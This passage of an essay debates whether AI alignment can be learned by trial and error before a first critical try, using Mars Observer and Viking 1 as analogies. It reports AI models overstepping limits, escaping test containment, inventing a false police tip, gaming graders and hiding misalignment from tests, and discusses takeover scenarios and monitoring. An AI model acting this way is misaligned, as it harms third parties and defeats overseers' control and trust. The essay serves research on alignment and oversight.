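The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) examined about 60 possible failures and found conclusive evidence for none. It judged the most probable cause to be a leak of oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn. Small amounts had probably leaked past valves during the long cruise. When the tanks were pressurised, the oxidiser would have met fuel in the titanium tubing, reacted and burst the line. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer*, escaping gas and fuel would probably then have set the probe spinning and put its computer into an emergency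 mode that interrupted the stored commands, including the one to turn the transmitter back on.

The essay differs from the board on one detail, placing the explosion at an engine restart. The probe fell silent earlier, during pressurisation.

Engineers had turned off Mars Observer's transmitter to protect its tubes from the shock of small explosive charges that opened valves in the fuel system, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*. The board found that nobody had qualified the tubes to withstand that shock. This gap in testing left NASA without data that might have explained the loss, and the laboratory could not rule out an electrical short or a computer failure in its own review. SpaceX, by contrast, had telemetry to work from after its own loss in April 2023.

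Yudkowsky concludes that experience, ground tests, exact knowledge of the physics and years of careful planning were not enough for Mars Observer to succeed. The probe resembled earlier ones but was not identical to any of them, and no test on Earth fully reproduced eleven months of weightlessness in a vacuum. He accepts that the preparation helped and thinks it is why the mission came so close to working.

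The board's findings make the failure look more avoidable than that. NASA had planned a cheap mission based on a production-line satellite, and it kept to that approach even after the probe had become quite different. Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures* (2023) explains that the propulsion system came from an Earth-orbiting satellite and was never designed to wait months in space before being pressurised. The board criticised excessive reliance on inherited hardware, software and procedures, and called the barriers between fuel and oxidiser inappropriate for an interplanetary journey. It found no direct link between these wider weaknesses and the loss. But anyone who had compared this mission with the satellite's usual work would have had good reason to look at the valves.

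After the loss, engineers on Earth measured how fast oxidiser could pass through the valves and tested what happened when it mixed with the fuel. The results supported the board's explanation without proving it. They also suggest that ground tests could reveal at least part of the fault once engineers knew what to test. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that hardening the right component would probably have prevented each of the historical disasters Yudkowsky cites, but that nobody knew beforehand which component it was. More money for testing helps with this only if some of it is spent looking for differences between the test and the real mission.

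NASA also got another attempt when it put copies of several of the lost instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the probe's loss was final only for those who had staked part of their careers on the mission, and that humanity survived to learn from it.

His other probe, Viking 1, is better described as a success, although he uses it as a warning. It landed on Mars in 1976 and worked for six years, though NASA had planned for only 90 days. Its engineers had expected unforeseen problems and built it to accept new software by radio. When the battery began to degrade, they sent an update in November 1982 to manage it better. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. The radio link let engineers fix many faults, but not one that disabled the link itself. Yudkowsky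 compares such a link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up without removing its weight.

This is a fair warning about any plan to correct a powerful AI after deployment, since the AI might interfere with the means of correction. But Viking 1 is also evidence that people can get a machine to work on another planet without touching it, and that a repair channel is worth having even if it can fail.

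Yudkowsky's essay also contains his best answer to Christiano's argument about cost. He writes that careful engineering starts from a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and that the expensive part is making it work in practice. He imagines asking aerospace engineers to apply their methods to creating a contagious virus that safely stops people ageing. They would refuse at any budget, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. Christiano's three prices all assume that some amount of extra effort would bring success. That was true of the Saturn V, whose builders understood what a working rocket had to do. For superintelligence, it depends on whether researchers can first learn enough from weaker systems to produce a design that ought to work for reasons they understand.

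## Whether alignment can be improved by trial and error before the first critical try

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thought Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims, and he drew the same distinction a year later when discussing Starship.

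Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot before the first critical try. They had toy models of alignment failures to experiment on, and they could measure how far they still were from understanding what goes on inside an AI. He thought they could even study deception before any AI was good enough at it to be dangerous. His position depends on this early learning, because he also wrote that no current plan for aligning AI was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration.

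Christiano conceded that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, and that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Nobody might therefore be forced to solve it "until it's too late". SpaceX cannot sell launches on a rocket that keeps exploding, but an AI with the wrong goals might write good software for years. Christiano concluded that this makes alignment vastly harder for institutions to solve, though not much harder as a scientific problem.

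Some failures do delay products. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. But OpenAI could see this problem, whereas Christiano's concession matters most for problems that neither developers nor customers notice.

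### What makes a try critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the phrase in a 2024 essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. He tied it to the point when AIs first have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning they could take over the world if they tried. Before that point, he wrote, people can still learn from failures. For example, they might catch an AI attempting a takeover and study what led to it.

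AIs could have this advantage in several ways. A single AI might be able to take over alone, or a group might coordinate to do so. Many AIs might also seek power separately until people had lost control to them collectively. Carlsmith thought people could plausibly prevent a takeover by a single AI by never letting one system become that powerful. He thought the other cases would be harder to avoid if superhuman AIs worked throughout the economy. So how many critical tries there are, if any, depends partly on how people deploy AI.

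One commenter objected that a try can be critical even if no AI could seize power at the time. People might make misaligned AIs essential to the world economy and realise five years later that they cannot undo it, and nobody would have known which try was critical.

Another objection is that the "first critical try" should be called the last try, since it would follow many earlier ones and a failure would end the series. "Last" describes the consequences more accurately and makes it clearer that people can practise beforehand. But "first" describes the conditions correctly, because no earlier AI would have been in a position to win. Similarly, Mars Observer was the first of its kind even though it followed many other probes.

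### How iteration can break down

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that people probably survive if developers can see problems and keep fixing them, so anyone trying to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where this process fails. This is a reason to study those cases, but it doesn't show that they are likely.

Two possible causes were already well known: a sudden jump in ability, and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth added others that need neither. In one of his examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thought the same would happen with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains an AI towards behaviour people rate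 highly. The method fixes some problems, but it also favours whatever mistakes the raters tend to overlook. A rocket company would have a similar problem if each redesign also made its sensors less likely to report a leak.

Developers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagined asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that people could build at home. The generator works perfectly in every test, but nobody thinks to ask whether it is easy to turn into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. Laboratory tests showed that engines ran more smoothly on it, but the harm to people appeared only after decades of widespread use. SpaceX's engine test also failed to reveal the weakness of the launch pad's concrete, but the launch exposed it within seconds.

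His last case, taken from an earlier post by Christiano, concerns what developers measure. Trial and error works for persuading Bob to vote for Alice, because it is easy to check how he votes, but not for finding out whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force that experiments until reported crime falls may have learned only how to discourage reports. People can correct such measures for a while, but Christiano expected the corrections to become too complicated for human reasoning. Christiano might defend iteration against Yudkowsky, but he had already described one way it could fail.

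Wentworth considered the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answered that it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century abilities. So whether a hidden fault is fatal depends largely on how much damage it can do before someone finds it.

### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky answered the view held by Christiano and Carlsmith, without naming either, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He said he had never claimed that people should learn nothing from earlier AIs or work everything out from theory. He argued that people may learn a great deal from earlier AIs but still not enough.

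Yudkowsky used France before the Second World War as an example. French commanders had learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would have worked well in that war. France could also lose many soldiers and small battles without losing the country. But in May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than the French had thought possible, and France fell. He called it a fallacy to conclude that a project is recoverable because many of its parts are.

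Developers can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to win a struggle for control. Yudkowsky thought the change from such AIs to a superintelligence would be much larger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that experiments alone remove the danger. But it includes no estimate of how much of what people learn from weaker AIs would carry over to stronger ones, which is the main disagreement. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that Germany's attack succeeded even though it was a one-shot problem too. Having only one try makes failure worse, but the odds of failure depend on how well people have prepared.

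As a reason for optimism, Christiano wrote in 2022 that developers train AI continuously as its intelligence gradually increases, so their methods never have to handle a "drastic" shift from low to high intelligence. The methods used on GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, did not have to work on GPT-5.4. Each set of methods only had to work on the next model, and developers could then adjust them.

We can calculate what this requires by assuming that the methods have the same chance of carrying over at every step and that the steps are independent.

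| Chance at each step | All of 5 steps succeed | All of 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |

The 20-step column is too pessimistic if most of the steps come before an AI could take control, because developers can fix failures in those steps and continue. Only the later steps have to work on the first try. If there are five of them, each with a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of disaster is still about 23 percent.

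Gradual progress also has two limits. The first is that it may leave little time to study each model. Christiano himself expected that there might be only a few years between AI doing a tiny part of intellectual work and AI doing most of it. The second is that a small increase in ability can give an AI a major new option, if it makes the AI just able to win when its slightly weaker predecessor was not.

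Carlsmith's hope of catching an AI in a failed takeover is a partial answer, since some AIs will misjudge when to act. An AI that tries too early gives its developers a warning, provided they notice the attempt.

### Failures that developers caught in 2026

In 2026, AI developers had several non-critical failures that are comparable to SpaceX's lost prototypes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's AI, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the internet.

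Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the model did, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case, dating from January, while preparing records for an outside evaluator. They then screened about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious. The search was thorough, but Claude may have missed cases if it tends to overlook its own kind of mistake.

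Anthropic also changed its safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

A further Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

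The form was for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and Claude made up a sighting. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the date as 18 July and says that Claude's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says that Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but that nobody had thought to rule out forms in general. The tip was harmless because the police system marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

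OpenAI noticed its own failure much faster. On 20 September a research model in a supposedly isolated training environment reached an outside service. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

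OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It added controls at two layers, abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more measures to improve alignment. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again. The first halt had followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, 33 days before the new escape, had already set out plans for more secure research environments and wider monitoring.

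By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, after which the model's output must end within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

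OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of AI ability. The guidelines are OpenAI's own, whereas SpaceX had to satisfy the FAA before flying Starship again.

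Both companies were using test-fail-fix, but they learned of failures differently from SpaceX. An exploding rocket is impossible to miss, whereas Anthropic had the record of its January incident for about seven months before anyone found it. SpaceX took about as long to investigate its first Starship explosion, rebuild the pad and fly again.

Most of the changes also improved containment more than alignment. They resemble Starship's stronger launch pad and quicker destruct system, which limit the damage from a failure without making the engines more reliable. Containment keeps more failures non-critical. But OpenAI's training already penalised the kind of escape that happened on 20 September, and the model still escaped. So these incidents are better evidence that developers can learn to contain today's models than that they can learn to align them.

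### When the model responds to the test

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned". He expected developers to succeed if they only had to train away misbehaviour that is easy to detect, a task he compared to building the steam engine. But he thought the real difficulty might be closer to that of the Apollo programme, and that experience had not yet provided much evidence either way.

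Hubinger's reason is that the known failures were easy to recognise. Misaligned models wrote their bad reasoning in their chain of thought, the text a model produces to work through a problem before it answers, and they misbehaved in scenarios that researchers had staged. He expected later models to hide their misalignment better, and saw signs that they were already improving at recognising when they were being tested.

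Experience did change his mind about one danger. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, at 5 to 10 percent. After larger models went through that stage without becoming misaligned, he lowered it to between 1 and 5 percent. He worried most about training AIs on long projects such as running a company, which rewards them for gathering resources and influence. He had put the chance of catastrophe from this at 20 to 25 percent, but developers had done too little of this training for him to learn much from the results.

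*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, examined a related problem. It tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the person or program that scores its work. This is normally hard to tell because the grader and the users mostly want the same thing. The researchers therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. When they observed which side each version followed, later versions sided more with the grader.

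Trial and error works only if better test results mean a better system. Suppose developers find a fault, change the training and see the score improve. If the model is trying to please the grader, it may have lost the fault or learned when to hide it, and the score is the same in both cases. Further rounds of testing can then make the problem worse, as with Wentworth's software executive. SpaceX's tests can also mislead when they differ from a real flight, but a rocket does not behave differently because engineers are testing it.

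The study covered a single run without safety training, and the researchers had planted the conflicting beliefs, so the study does not show how often released models behave this way. It also supports Christiano's argument, because the researchers learned about an important alignment problem from a system that could not take over the world.

Hubinger proposes experimenting on models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault, to check whether a training method removes the fault or merely hides it. He also hopes to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A more capable model may get better at acting well in a test, but it is less clear that it would get better at not thinking about the test. Developers might eventually have to trust a training method on a model whose behaviour they can no longer judge, and their best evidence would come from these earlier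 experiments. That evidence would be weak if the planted fault did not closely resemble the real one, and Mars Observer's ground tests had the same weakness.

Christiano believes in experiments but is still worried about the outcome. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. If he is right about the timing, a developer that takes seven months to discover each failure could discover about five in succession.
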